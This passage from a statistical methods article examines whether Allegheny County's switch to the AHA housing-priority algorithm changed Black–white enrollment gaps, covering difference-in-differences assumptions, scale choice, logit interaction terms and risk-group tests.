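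Staff may also change how they work before the official switch. Suppose workers who had heard about bias in the VI-SPDAT began trying harder to reach Black clients in early 2020, and this raised the Black rate for the whole "before" period by 1 point. Without their efforts, the rate would have been 13.5%, the Black increase would have been 6.0 points, and the difference-in-differences would have been +0.3 instead of −0.7. Clients who were waiting when the tool changed also complicate the comparison. The housing study classifies people by assessment date, so someone assessed in July 2020 who enrolled in October counts as "before". An analyst could leave out assessments from the months around the switch to see whether the result changes.

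### Checking earlier trends

Researchers can't see how the gap would have moved after August 2020 without AHA, but they can see how it moved earlier. An *event study* estimates the gap in each period and compares it with the gap just before the change. Suppose a large agency's gap was −9, −11, −10 and −10 points in the four quarters before it adopted a new score, and −7 in the first quarter afterward. Using the last quarter before the switch as the baseline, the event study plots +1, −1 and 0 for the three quarters before the baseline and +3 for the quarter after the switch. If the earlier points stay close to zero, the two groups were moving together before the switch, which makes parallel trends more believable. A drift before the official date can also reveal anticipation.

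The method works without an unexposed group. Shahn and Hatfield describe a study of childhood vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, which reached every country. Vaccination rates fell by 1.14 percentage points less in countries with strong universal health coverage than in countries with weak coverage. Rates in the two sets of countries had fluctuated similarly before 2020, which the researchers offered as support for parallel trends.

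Many researchers test whether the earlier differences are statistically significant and treat a nonsignificant result as reassurance. Roth and colleagues warn that these tests often have low power, so a real divergence can go unnoticed. Reporting only the studies that pass can add further bias. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025) instead uses an *equivalence test*, in which the researcher specifies the largest divergence that would be harmless and must show that the data rule out anything larger. *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes ranking the change at the time of the policy among the changes in earlier periods. If it is no larger than the usual fluctuations, there is little reason to attribute it to the policy.

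In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, Rambachan and Roth (2023) drop the requirement that the trends match exactly and ask how large the mismatch could be before the conclusion fails. In one version of their method, the researcher assumes that any divergence between consecutive periods after the policy is at most *M* times the largest one before it. Setting *M* to 0 restores exact parallel trends.

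In the made-up agency, the gap moved by at most 2 points from one quarter to the next before the switch, and then by +3 points at the switch. With *M* = 1, up to 2 points of that movement could be unrelated to the tool, in either direction, so the difference between the tool's effects on the two groups is between +1 and +5. With *M* = 1.5, the range is 0 to +6. The finding that the tool favored Black clients therefore holds only if the mismatch at the switch was less than 1.5 times the largest earlier one. The mismatch can build up over time, so the range for the second quarter after the switch would be wider. The published method also widens the range to allow for sampling error.

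A second version suits a gap that was already changing at a steady rate before the switch. It extends that trend past the switch and limits how sharply the slope can change.

Either version can mislead if it starts from the wrong earlier data. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes an estimate of +6.7 that looked robust under the first version because the analysis had pooled several cohorts, some of which were already diverging. Without those cohorts, the effect was close to zero. The second version was too imprecise to help. Averages across three housing programs could hide the same problem. Which past disruptions resemble the present one also matters, and *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) lets the researcher weight some earlier periods more than others.

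### The pandemic and the switch

Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order took effect on March 23, 2020, five months before the switch, and ended in Allegheny County 27 days after the switch, on September 24. Cheng and colleagues report that the order, together with federal COVID-19 requirements, forced the department to change its programs quickly to reduce the number of unhoused clients. Enrollment rates rose for both races while the order was in force.

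The study's totals also suggest that much of the increase had little to do with how the county ranked people. Before the switch, about 22 of roughly 135 monthly assessments of Black and white single adults led to enrollment. Afterward, about 25 of roughly 117 did. Fewer people were competing for more places, so rates would probably have risen under either tool. This alone does not bias the difference-in-differences, but there would be bias if, for example, the additional places went mainly to people in shelters and one group was more likely to be in a shelter.

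Cheng and colleagues plotted enrollment by race for each quarter and marked the start of the order, its end and the first anniversary of its start. The gap narrowed briefly after the switch and the end of the order, then widened again in favor of white clients about a year after the order began. AHA could have caused the narrowing, but so could emergency programs that later wound down. The researchers found no statistically significant differences and note that the plot does not account for clients' risk.

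That plot is close to an event study, but it can provide little support for parallel trends. The "before" period averages roughly 200 assessments per race per quarter, so the standard error of one quarter's gap is nearly 4 points. The gap could change by several times the 0.7 points at issue without the change being statistically significant. A sensitivity analysis like Rambachan and Roth's would probably be inconclusive too. Even with no sampling error, a mismatch of more than 0.7 points between the trends could reverse the sign of the estimate. The earlier quarters also include the change to the VI-SPDAT score bands in late 2018 and the first months of the pandemic, so they were not a typical period.

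The mix of clients also changed. Recorded chronic homelessness rose from 25.2% to 35.4% among Black clients and from 29.8% to 38.6% among white clients, increases of 10.2 and 8.8 points. Suppose that chronically homeless clients of both races always enroll at a rate of 30% and everyone else at 10%, whichever tool the county uses. The change in mix would then raise the Black rate by 2.0 points and the white rate by 1.8, moving the gap by about 0.3 points in Black clients' favor. Under these assumptions, the change in the gap with the mix held fixed would be about −1.0 instead of −0.7. The average AHA score also rose more for Black clients (from 6.5 to 7.1) than for white clients (from 6.3 to 6.6). Neither shift obviously explains why the gap did not narrow.

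Some of the increase in chronic homelessness may be due to better record-keeping. The share of clients whose gender was unknown fell from 7.0% to 0.1% among Black clients and from 5.8% to 0.1% among white clients, which suggests that staff began recording information more thoroughly around the same time. The pandemic may also have kept people homeless for longer. If the new assessment process led staff to identify more clients as chronically homeless, and so eligible for more programs, controlling for chronic homelessness would remove part of the tool's effect.

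The researchers' regressions hold chronic homelessness and other client characteristics fixed and include terms for the year and season of each assessment. Those terms account for changes that affected everyone, such as a general increase in places. They can't remove a pandemic effect that differed by race, because they apply the same adjustment to Black and white clients.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that changes in housing policy and in the mix of clients during the pandemic may explain part of what they found. To attribute their findings to AHA, they have to assume that no factor missing from the data influenced workers' decisions and also changed at the time of the switch. Information that clients mentioned during assessments but that never reached the county's records could violate this assumption. They could not find another observational design that would avoid the problem.

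## Percentage points, ratios and odds can disagree

The 0.7-point widening comes from subtracting one enrollment rate from another. Dividing the same rates gives a slightly different picture:

| Scale | Before the switch | After the switch | Racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black rate minus white rate | −3.1 points | −3.8 points | Wider |
| Black rate divided by white rate | 0.82 | 0.84 | Narrower |
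| Black odds divided by white odds | 0.79 | 0.80 | Almost unchanged |

The last row is the *odds ratio*. Before the switch, the odds of enrolling were 14.5 to 85.5 for Black clients and 17.6 to 82.4 for white clients, a ratio of 0.794. Afterward the ratio was 0.797, a rise so small that rounding in the published rates could reverse it. The changes in both ratios are also well within the range expected from chance.

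The scales can disagree because the two rates started at different levels and both rose. The Black rate gained fewer points than the white rate, but it started lower, so it grew by 34% while the white rate grew by 32%. When two unequal rates rise and the gap in points stays the same, their ratio moves closer to 1. For the ratio to stay the same, the gap in points has to widen.

Ratios also depend on whether the analyst counts enrolling or not enrolling. Before the switch, Black clients were 3.8% more likely than white clients to not enroll, and afterward they were 5.0% more likely. The disparity therefore widened for not enrolling even though it narrowed for enrolling. The odds ratio avoids this problem because swapping the outcomes only replaces it with its reciprocal.

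### Parallel trends on which scale?

The choice of scale also affects what the comparison assumes. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, point out that a "trend" has no meaning until the researcher picks a scale, and that there is typically no logical reason to prefer one. In their example, one group's rate rises from 5% to 10%, and another's would rise from 35% to 40% without the policy. These trends are parallel in percentage points. But the first rate doubled, so an analyst who assumed equal proportional growth would expect the second to reach 70%. If the policy had no effect, the analyst would wrongly conclude that it had lowered the second rate by 30 points.

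In the housing data, each version of the assumption implies a different Black rate after the switch:

| If the Black rate had changed like the white rate | Implied Black rate | Actual rate (19.5%) minus implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| By the same number of points (+5.7) | 20.2% | −0.7 points |
| By the same proportion (× 1.32) | 19.2% | +0.3 points |
| By the same proportion in odds (× 1.42) | 19.4% | +0.1 points |

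Taken at face value, the first row means the new tool favored white clients, and the other two mean it slightly favored Black clients.

*Interpretation of nonlinear difference-in-differences* (Barkowski, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which the choice of scale reverses a policy's apparent effect. An outcome rises from 1,222 to 3,288 in the treated group and from 2,460 to 5,156 in the control group. The treated group gained 630 less than the control group, but its outcome grew 2.7-fold, compared with 2.1-fold in the control group. The policy therefore looks harmful on the original scale and helpful on a logarithmic scale, which compares proportional growth.

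Barkowski explains that trends can't be parallel in both percentage points and either ratios or odds unless the groups start at the same rate or their rates don't change over time. Odds have one more exception, when the rates mirror each other around 50%, for example if one group rises from 20% to 40% and the other from 60% to 80%. None of these conditions holds in Allegheny County, where the two groups started at different rates and the pandemic would probably have raised enrollment under either tool.

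A related result concerns transformations of each person's outcome, such as replacing earnings with their logarithm. Roth and Sant'Anna (2022), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that parallel trends holds under every order-preserving transformation in essentially three cases:

- The policy is as good as randomly assigned.
- Without the policy, the distribution of outcomes in each group would stay the same over time.
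- The population is a mixture of people who fit the first description and people who fit the second.

For a yes-or-no outcome, such a transformation only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, so parallel trends still holds if it held before. But ratios and odds transform the group's rate instead of each client's outcome, so Barkowski's stricter condition is the relevant one here.

A scale can sometimes be ruled out because it implies a rate below 0% or above 100%. Ahn and Kasahara (2026), in *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity*, reanalyzed a study of complaint rates after a 2012 reform under the Dodd–Frank Act, a US financial law. Assuming parallel trends in percentage points implied that, without the reform, the complaint rate would have fallen below zero. Using a method that keeps rates within their limits changed the estimated effect from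 a decline in service quality to an improvement. Assuming equal proportional growth can imply a rate above 100%, since doubling a rate of 60% gives 120%. Assuming equal growth in odds never implies an impossible rate. At enrollment rates of 15% to 23%, all three scales give possible values, so none can be ruled out this way.

Earlier trends may help if the gap was steadier on one scale than on the others. But if both rates were flat before the switch, the trends look parallel on every scale. Roth and Sant'Anna add that parallel trends before a policy are neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel trends after it.

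### Logistic regression and log-odds

The regressions so far have predicted the enrollment rate directly. *Logistic regression*, or *logit*, predicts the natural logarithm of the odds, known as the *log-odds*. A rate of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A rate of 20% has odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39, and a rate of 80% has odds of 4 and log-odds of +1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any number the equation produces converts back to a rate between 0 and 100%.

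For the four housing rates, the equation is

Log-odds of enrolling = −1.544 − 0.231 × Black + 0.352 × Post + 0.004 × (Black × Post)

Adding up the terms that apply and raising *e* (about 2.718) to that sum gives the odds. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the rate. For Black clients after the switch, the terms add up to −1.419, so the odds are 0.242 and the rate is 0.242 / 1.242, or 19.5%.

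The coefficient on Black, −0.231, is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio before the switch, 0.794. The interaction coefficient is harder to interpret. Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd, in *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, describe it as essentially the logarithm of a ratio of two odds ratios, here 0.797 divided by 0.794. It is slightly positive here but was −0.007 in the linear regression, although both equations reproduce the same four rates.

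Cheng and colleagues write their equations as if the outcome were enrollment itself, but they fit them by logistic regression. Their main interaction coefficients therefore measure changes in log-odds, though they describe them as changes in service rates. The sign of such a coefficient doesn't show whether the gap in percentage points grew or shrank.

### Converting an interaction back to percentage points

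Suppose that after a switch to the new algorithm, the white enrollment rate rises from 25% to 50% and the Black rate from 10% to 25%. The odds triple in both groups, so the logit interaction coefficient is zero, yet the gap widens from −15 to −25 points. This happens because the same change in log-odds moves a rate more near 50% than near 0 or 100%. If the Black rate instead rose to 27%, the coefficient would be +0.10, but the gap would still widen by 8 points.

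In *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* (2003), Ai and Norton warned that the interaction effect in logit and probit (a similar model) can have the opposite sign from what researchers infer, and that standard software did not calculate its statistical significance. Their solution is to convert the results to predicted probabilities and take the difference-in-differences, which here is −8 percentage points.

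Puhani (2008), in *The Treatment Effect, the Cross Difference, and the Interaction Term*, argues that this number is not the effect of a policy, because in a logit model the gap in points would usually have changed even without the policy. He instead compares the predicted rate with the rate the model gives when the interaction coefficient is set to zero. In the example, those rates are 27% and 25%, so the effect is +2 points. The gap widened by 8 points, but it would have widened by 10 if Black and white odds had grown by the same factor. Puhani's effect always has the same sign as the interaction coefficient.

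According to Barkowski, Ai and Norton's calculation is right if parallel trends holds in percentage points, and Puhani's is right if it holds in log-odds. In Puhani's setting, the policy does not reach one of the groups. When both groups get the new tool, the +2 points are not the tool's whole effect on Black clients. They measure how much higher Black clients' enrollment rate was than it would have been if their log-odds had changed by the same amount as white clients'.

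When the regression also includes client characteristics, the size of the change in points depends on those characteristics. An analyst can average over them in four steps:

1. Fit the logistic regression with the characteristics and the interaction term.
2. Predict each client's chance of enrolling four times, as a Black and as a white client, before and after the switch, leaving their other characteristics as they are.
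3. Average each of the four predictions over all clients.
4. Calculate the gap before and after the switch from these averages, and subtract.

The result is the change in an adjusted gap, and it needs its own standard error. Karaca-Mandic and colleagues show why using fictitious data on 3,000 people. The coefficient on the interaction of age and being female was negative and far from significant. After conversion to probabilities, each extra year of age raised the probability of the outcome by 1.4 percentage points for women and 1.0 for men, a positive and generally significant difference.

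### Why a covariate can move a logit coefficient

Researchers often add characteristics to a regression one set at a time and treat any movement in the race coefficient as a sign that those characteristics explain part of the gap. In a logit model, the coefficient can move even when the characteristic is equally common in both groups. Suppose half of the Black clients and half of the white clients are chronically homeless:

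| | White rate | Black rate | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronically homeless | 75% | 50% | −25 points | 0.33 |
| Not chronically homeless | 25% | 10% | −15 points | 0.33 |
| All clients | 50% | 30% | −20 points | 0.43 |

Chronic homelessness can't explain any of the racial gap here, because the same share of each group is chronically homeless. The overall gap in percentage points is the average of the two gaps above it, but the overall odds ratio is closer to 1 than the odds ratio in either row. Adding chronic homelessness to a logistic regression would therefore move the coefficient on Black from −0.85 to −1.10, even though there is no confounding. Statisticians call this property *non-collapsibility*. It arises because averaging rates and then converting the average to log-odds gives a different answer from averaging the log-odds.

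The shift tends to be larger when the added characteristics predict the outcome well, as they do in the housing study. Adding eligibility, age and gender to Cheng and colleagues' regressions raised the pseudo-R², a measure of how well a logistic model fits, from 0.03 to 0.28. Non-collapsibility alone would have pushed the coefficient on Black further from zero, but the coefficient moved closer, from −0.19 to −0.15. Differences in eligibility, age and gender may therefore account for somewhat more of the gap than the change in the coefficient suggests. Comparing average predicted probabilities with and without these characteristics would avoid the problem.

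### Choosing a model and a scale

The alternative to a logit is a *linear probability model*, the kind of regression in the earlier examples. Its interaction coefficient needs no conversion and does not change when a characteristic unrelated to race and period is added. It can also use cases that a logit model has to drop. Among the 399 assessments that used Alt-AHA, nobody without a recorded disability enrolled. No finite logit coefficient can produce a rate of exactly zero, so Cheng and colleagues' software left out 28 assessments once they controlled for disability.

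The linear model assumes each characteristic adds the same number of percentage points whatever the client's starting chance, so with several characteristics it can predict rates below zero or above 100%. If one group's rate is near zero, it has little room to fall, and its smaller decline may appear in the model as an interaction, which can be misread as a real difference between the groups. The research blog Data Colada argues that switching to a linear model hides the interaction problem without fixing it.

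In *Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences with Repeated Cross Sections*, Wooldridge (2026) recommends starting with the linear model and trying a logit as a check when the data cover different people in each period. His logit version assumes parallel trends in log-odds, then converts the estimates to probabilities. He used more than 500,000 survey responses to estimate how an immigration enforcement program affected the use of food assistance among Hispanic US citizens. The linear model estimated a fall of 1.88 percentage points, and the logit estimated a fall of 1.72. The estimates were further apart when he allowed separate trends for groups of areas that joined the program in different years, at 3.71 points for the linear model and 4.55 for the logit.

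Barkowski cautions that a researcher who switches from a linear model to a logit may change the parallel trends assumption without noticing. Wooldridge's check is still useful, because if the two models agree, the conclusion does not depend on which assumption is right. If they disagree, the researcher has to defend one of the assumptions.

An analyst can fit a logit and still report percentage points, so the choice of reporting scale is separate from the choice of model. Percentage points suit an agency that wants to know how many places the gap amounts to. In Allegheny County, the gap grew from 31 to 38 enrollments per 1,000 assessments. The ratio is better for comparing clients' chances when the supply of housing changes. If half the vacancies disappeared and both rates fell by half, the gap would shrink from −3.8 to −1.9 points, but a Black client would still be 84% as likely to enroll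 as a white client.

Odds ratios are mainly useful for fitting models. Results in odds approximate proportional effects when the outcome is rare (Lee and Lee, 2023, *Difference in Differences and Ratio in Ratios for Limited Dependent Variables*), but at the county's rates the odds ratio exaggerates the relative disparity (0.80 instead of 0.84). If evaluators choose the main scale before seeing the results and publish all four rates, it is harder to pick whichever scale makes the new tool look best.

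## Testing whether the gap changed within risk groups

The overall gap averages over clients with very different chances of getting a place, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose an agency's Black and white clients have the same mix of risk scores, and the gaps before and after a switch to a new tool are as follows:

| Risk group | Share of clients | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
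| High | 20% | −10 points | 0 points | +10 points |
| Medium | 40% | −5 points | −5 points | 0 points |
| Low | 40% | 0 points | −5 points | −5 points |
| All | 100% | −4 points | −4 points | 0 points |

The gap closed among the clients the agency most wants to reach and opened among those it considers least urgent, but neither change is visible in the bottom row.

### Where a new ranking should matter

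Vacancies go to the highest scorers, so racial differences in how the tool ranks people, or in how staff use the ranking, affect the most places near the top of the scale. In the Centre for Social Data Analytics' pre-launch simulation, using AHA changed who received 239 of the 415 beds for single adults and youth. People who gained a bed had an average AHA score of 9.19, and those who lost one averaged 4.57. The switch was therefore expected to affect low scorers too, because each bed that moves to a high scorer is one that someone else, usually with a lower score, would have received.

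The enrollment records show such a shift. The regression that Cheng and colleagues used to compare Black and white clients at equal AHA scores also includes the product of the score and Post. With client characteristics, year and season held fixed, each extra point of AHA score changed the log-odds of enrolling by only −0.01 before the switch. The coefficient on Score × Post was 0.31 (standard error 0.04), so each extra point added about 0.30 after the switch. Before the switch, a client with a score of 9 had about the same odds of enrolling as a similar client with a score of 4. Afterward, the client with the 9 had about 4.5 times the odds. In a version without the year and season terms, the odds fell after the switch for clients who scored 6 or less and rose for those who scored 7 or more.

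That is strong evidence that the county began to serve different people. But this regression can't show whether the racial gap changed, because it has only one race coefficient for both periods.

### The model with risk groups

To let the gap change differently at different levels of risk, Cheng and colleagues divided clients into three groups by AHA score. In their second model, High is 1 for scores of 9 or 10, and Medium is 1 for scores of 5 to 8. Clients with scores of 1 to 4 have 0 on both, which makes low risk the *base group* that the others are compared with. Written out, the model is

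Log-odds of enrolling = b₀ + b₁ Post + b₂ Black + b₃ Score + b₄ Medium + b₅ High + b₆ (Black × Post) + b₇ (Medium × Post) + b₈ (High × Post) + b₉ (Medium × Black) + b₁₀ (High × Black) + b₁₁ (Medium × Black × Post) + b₁₂ (High × Black × Post) + controls

The controls and the sample of 6,143 assessments are the same as in the first regression. With all the controls included, the estimates are:

| Term | Estimate (standard error) | Meaning, in log-odds |
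|---|---|---|
| Post | −0.83 (0.49) | Change for low-risk white clients, apart from general differences between years |
| Black | 0.16 (0.19) | Racial gap in the low-risk group before the switch |
| Score | 0.06 (0.05) | Difference for each extra point within a risk group |
| Medium | −0.05 (0.25) | Difference between medium- and low-risk white clients before the switch, beyond what Score accounts for |
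| High | −0.25 (0.35) | The same for high-risk white clients |
| Black × Post | −0.59 (0.64) | Change in the racial gap in the low-risk group |
| Medium × Post | 0.65 (0.46) | Change for medium-risk white clients minus the change for low-risk white clients |
| High × Post | 1.34 (0.46) | The same for high-risk white clients |
| Medium × Black | −0.42 (0.24) | Medium-risk gap minus low-risk gap, before the switch |
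| High × Black | −0.51 (0.26) | High-risk gap minus low-risk gap, before the switch |
| Medium × Black × Post | 0.65 (0.70) | Change in the medium-risk gap minus the change in the low-risk gap |
| High × Black × Post | 0.93 (0.69) | Change in the high-risk gap minus the change in the low-risk gap |

Only High × Post is statistically significant at the 5% level. It means that high-risk white clients' odds of enrolling rose relative to those of low-risk white clients, which reflects the new ranking.

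### Adding up the coefficients

Most of these numbers are differences from the low-risk group, so finding the gap in another group takes some addition. For high-risk clients before the switch, the gap is Black plus High × Black, or 0.16 − 0.51 = −0.35. After the switch, Black × Post and High × Black × Post also apply, which gives −0.35 − 0.59 + 0.93 = −0.01. The same steps for each group give:

| Risk group | Gap before | Gap after | Change | Odds ratio before | Odds ratio after |
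|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.16 | −0.43 | −0.59 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Medium | −0.26 | −0.20 | +0.06 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| High | −0.35 | −0.01 | +0.34 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

If the estimates are taken at face value, high-risk Black clients had 30% lower odds of enrolling than similar white clients before the switch and almost equal odds afterward. The medium-risk gap barely changed. Among low-risk clients, a small advantage for Black clients became a larger disadvantage.

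Log-odds exaggerate the practical importance of the low-risk change, which looks like the largest of the three. If enrollment is rare among low scorers, even a large change in their odds ratio involves few places. Suppose that 5% of low-risk white clients and 30% of high-risk white clients enroll, both before and after the switch. The low-risk gap would then go from +0.8 to −1.7 percentage points, a change of 2.5 points. The high-risk gap would go from −6.8 to −0.2, a change of 6.6 points.

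### Testing the sum instead of the triple term

Cheng and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence that enrollment changed differently for Black and white clients in any risk group. They base this on the two triple terms, neither of which is statistically significant. But each triple term measures how much the change in a group's racial gap differs from the change in the low-risk group's gap, not the change in the group's own gap.

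A triple term can be zero when the gap within a risk group changed, and large when it didn't. If the gap narrowed by 0.40 in all three groups, both triple terms would be zero. If the low-risk gap widened by 0.93 and the high-risk gap stayed the same, the high-risk triple term would be 0.93, as in the housing study. In the study's actual estimate, 0.59 of the 0.93 comes from the gap widening among low-risk clients and 0.34 from the gap narrowing among high-risk clients.

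To test whether the high-risk gap changed, an analyst has to test the sum of Black × Post and High × Black × Post, which is +0.34. The paper does not report a standard error for this sum. It can't be worked out from the two printed standard errors alone, because the coefficients are correlated:

Variance of the sum = variance of Black × Post + variance of High × Black × Post + 2 × their covariance

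The covariance is strongly negative. If chance makes the estimated change in the low-risk group's gap too negative, Black × Post is too low and the triple term is too high by about the same amount, so the two errors cancel in the sum. If the estimates for the risk groups are otherwise nearly independent, the standard error of the sum is about √(0.69² − 0.64²), or 0.26. The narrowing of 0.34 is then about 1.3 standard errors from zero, so it is not statistically significant either.

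The paper's cautious conclusion therefore still holds, but the evidence about high-risk clients is considerably more precise than the triple term's standard error of 0.69 suggests, because most of that uncertainty comes from the low-risk group. An analyst with the data can get the exact standard error for the change in the high-risk gap by refitting the model with high risk as the base group, since the coefficient on Black × Post then equals that change.

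The distinction also helps explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. Cheng and colleagues plot enrollment by score and write that AHA reduced the disparity among high-risk clients, but after running regressions they report no evidence that the gap changed. The regression point estimates agree with the plot, since the high-risk gap nearly disappears, but the estimated change is too uncertain to rule out chance.

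### A triple interaction is not a triple difference

The product High × Black × Post is a *triple interaction*. A *triple difference* uses the same kind of product, but one of its three comparisons is between people a policy reaches and people it does not. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) uses "triple difference" for designs in which a person must meet two conditions to be treated, such as living in a state with the policy and belonging to the group it covers.

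A 1994 study by Jonathan Gruber is the classic example. Some US states required health insurance to cover the costs of childbirth, which made workers who were likely to use the coverage more expensive to employ. Gruber compared wages before and after the laws, in states with and without them, and between workers who were likely to use the coverage and those who were not. The states without the laws show how the wage gap between the two groups would have changed without them.

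The housing model has no unexposed control group, because the county used the new system for clients at every level of risk. Low-risk clients could still serve as a control group if the tool had no effect on them, an assumption Xu and colleagues call an *exclusion restriction*. This assumption is very unlikely to hold for a waiting list with a fixed number of places. In the county's simulation, the people who lost beds had low or middling AHA scores on average, and after the real switch, the odds of enrolling fell for clients with the lowest scores.

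Even Gruber's design could have a milder form of this problem. Caron (2026), in *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, points out that employers might have replaced workers who were likely to use the coverage with workers who were not, in which case the laws would have affected both groups. Caron instead estimates the difference between the effects on the two groups, without assuming that either effect is zero. This still requires states without the policy, and it assumes *parallel gaps*, meaning that without the policy, the gap between the groups would have changed by the same amount in both sets of states. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna note that some researchers also call this a triple difference, although it estimates something different and relies on different assumptions.

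### Can the pattern support a causal reading?

Without unexposed clients for comparison, a causal interpretation requires assuming parallel trends within each risk group. The sum of +0.34 measures the difference between AHA's effects on high-risk Black and white clients only if both groups' log-odds of enrollment would have changed by the same amount without AHA. Interpreting the low-risk and medium-risk gaps causally requires the same assumption about clients in those groups, and it could hold in one risk group but not another.

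A pandemic program that favored one race would not bias the triple term, as long as the program changed the gap in log-odds equally in the high- and low-risk groups. But the triple term is less useful because it measures only the difference between the two groups' changes. Suppose AHA widened the gap by 0.1 among high-risk clients and by 0.6 among low-risk clients. The triple term would be +0.5, which could be mistaken for an improvement for Black clients even though AHA widened the gap in both groups.

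A pattern across risk groups can still be informative if the tool would produce it and rival explanations would not. A general increase in outreach to Black clients, for example, would probably raise their enrollment at every level of risk, while a new ranking should have its largest effects where it most changes people's places on the list. In the county's simulation, 142 of the 239 people who gained a bed were Black, compared with 66 of the 239 who lost one. The Black clients who gained a bed had an average AHA score of 9.19, so the new ranking should narrow the gap among clients with scores of 9 or 10.

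The low-risk estimate fits less well with what the tool should produce. If staff treated everyone with the same low score alike, the gap should have moved toward zero as places went to people with higher scores. Instead, it went from slightly positive to clearly negative. With a standard error of 0.64, this could easily be chance, but it could also reflect something other than the score.

The pandemic could also explain why the gap narrowed in the high-risk group. AHA scores partly reflect predicted hospital use, so emergency housing programs that favored people in poor health would have tended to reach high scorers whichever tool the county used. These programs could have narrowed the gap if they reached more Black clients in that group. They are a less convincing explanation for the whole change in how closely enrollment follows AHA scores, because staff had no AHA scores before August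 2020.

Risk groups also differ in characteristics other than risk. Cheng and colleagues found that clients with a recorded disability scored about 1.9 points higher on AHA than otherwise similar clients, and chronically homeless clients about 0.6 points higher. Suppose the gap narrowed among chronically homeless people whatever their score, perhaps because a program for them began to reach more Black clients. The narrowing would be concentrated in the high-risk group and would look like an effect of the ranking. The study controls for chronic homelessness, but this would not remove the bias, because the model uses a single coefficient for chronic homelessness across both races and both periods.

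*Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of subgroup comparisons, which mix differences in how groups respond with differences in who belongs to them. It proposes adjusting the groups to have the same mix of other characteristics before comparing them, which can change the conclusion. When Caron reanalyzed Gruber's data, the simple comparison suggested that employers had passed the cost of the coverage on to the workers most likely to use it, but the evidence was weaker after accounting for other differences between the groups.

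Data from before a switch can help if the gap was already changing at different speeds in different risk groups. *Heterogeneous Policy Effects in Comparative Case Studies with Treated-Unit Microdata* (2026) assumes that the latest difference in trends before the switch would have persisted, and subtracts it. For example, if the high-risk gap narrowed by 2 points more than the average gap in the year before a switch and by 5 points more in the year after, the adjusted figure is 3 points. This method suits Allegheny County poorly because the last change before its switch includes the first months of the pandemic, and there is little reason to think that change would have continued at the same rate.

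### Cut points, small cells and multiple tests

Grouping the scores makes the results easier to read, but the results can depend on where the groups begin and end. Suppose the gap changed by −4 points among clients who scored 8, +1 among those who scored 9 and +9 among those who scored 10, with equal numbers of clients at each score. The change would be +5 in a high-risk group of 9s and 10s, +2 if the group also included the 8s, and +9 if it included only the 10s.

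Risk groups are best divided at the scores where the agency's own rules change how it treats people. According to Allegheny County DHS, the single adults most likely to get permanent supportive housing or rapid rehousing are those with a score of 10. That description dates from 2026, but if it also held in 2020, the housing study's top group, which starts at 9, combines people who had high priority for these programs with people who often didn't get into them. A two-group version of the model gives almost the same change for the high-risk group (+0.33), but its top group also starts at 9, so it doesn't test whether the result depends on where the groups are divided.

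Wide groups can also hide differences in scores within them. The model assumes that an extra point within a group adds 0.06 to the log-odds in both periods, but the study's other regression suggests that it added about 0.30 after the switch. If medium-risk Black clients scored 0.2 points higher on average than medium-risk white clients after the switch, the estimated gap would move by about 0.05 in Black clients' favor, which is close to the entire estimated change of 0.06 in the medium-risk gap.

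Narrower groups reduce this problem but leave fewer people in each combination of race, period and risk group. The uncertainty of an odds ratio depends mainly on the smallest counts used to calculate it. Suppose 10 of 200 low-risk white clients and 6 of 200 low-risk Black clients enroll. The gap in log-odds is −0.53, with a standard error of 0.53, and it would close if four more Black clients enrolled. If 60 of 200 clients of each race enrolled instead, the standard error would be 0.22.

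The low-risk cells in the housing study appear to be about this small. After the switch, the regression sample has roughly 1,000 assessments of Black clients and 800 of white clients, spread over three risk groups. In the model without client characteristics, the standard errors are about what one would expect if only eight or so low-risk clients of each race had enrolled in that period. Because low risk is the base group, these few clients affect both triple terms. Using a larger group as the base would make the reported coefficients more precise, but it would not change the estimated gap in any group.

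Testing several groups also makes a false positive more likely. If the gap changed in no group, three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result, and ten tests, one for each score, have a 40% chance. One remedy is a stricter threshold, such as 1.7% for each of three tests. Another is to test jointly whether the gap changed in any group, then test the groups separately only if the joint test is significant.

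Neither remedy accounts for hypotheses that come from looking at the data. Cheng and colleagues saw in their plots that the gap before the switch was concentrated among clients who scored 9 or 10 and seemed to close afterward. They then tested this idea on the same records. A gap that stands out partly by chance will tend to shrink in the next period whatever the agency does. A fairer test would fix the risk groups in advance and use new data, such as later assessments from the county or records from another agency that switched tools.

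## Which score defines the risk groups

Before dividing clients into risk groups, an analyst has to choose a score. The housing system offers at least five, and a client can be high-risk on one and low-risk on another:

| Score | Period it covers | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| The score staff saw | Both, but from different tools | Did staff treat Black and white clients alike when they saw the same number? |
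| VI-SPDAT score | Before the switch | Did clients whom the survey ranked alike enroll at the same rate? |
| Posted score | After the switch | Did clients with the same place in the new ranking enroll at the same rate? |
| Retrospective AHA score | Both | Did the gap change among clients whom AHA ranks alike? |
| Score from a later version of AHA | Both, if the county reruns it | Did the gap change among clients who are alike under a newer definition of risk? |

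The score staff saw can differ from the one the same tool should have given. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child protection screening when the software displayed some wrong scores. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, call workers used their experience and outside information to send cases for investigation even when the displayed score was low. Analysts need the displayed score to measure how closely staff followed the tool, and a corrected score to determine whether staff were right to depart from it.

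### One score for both periods

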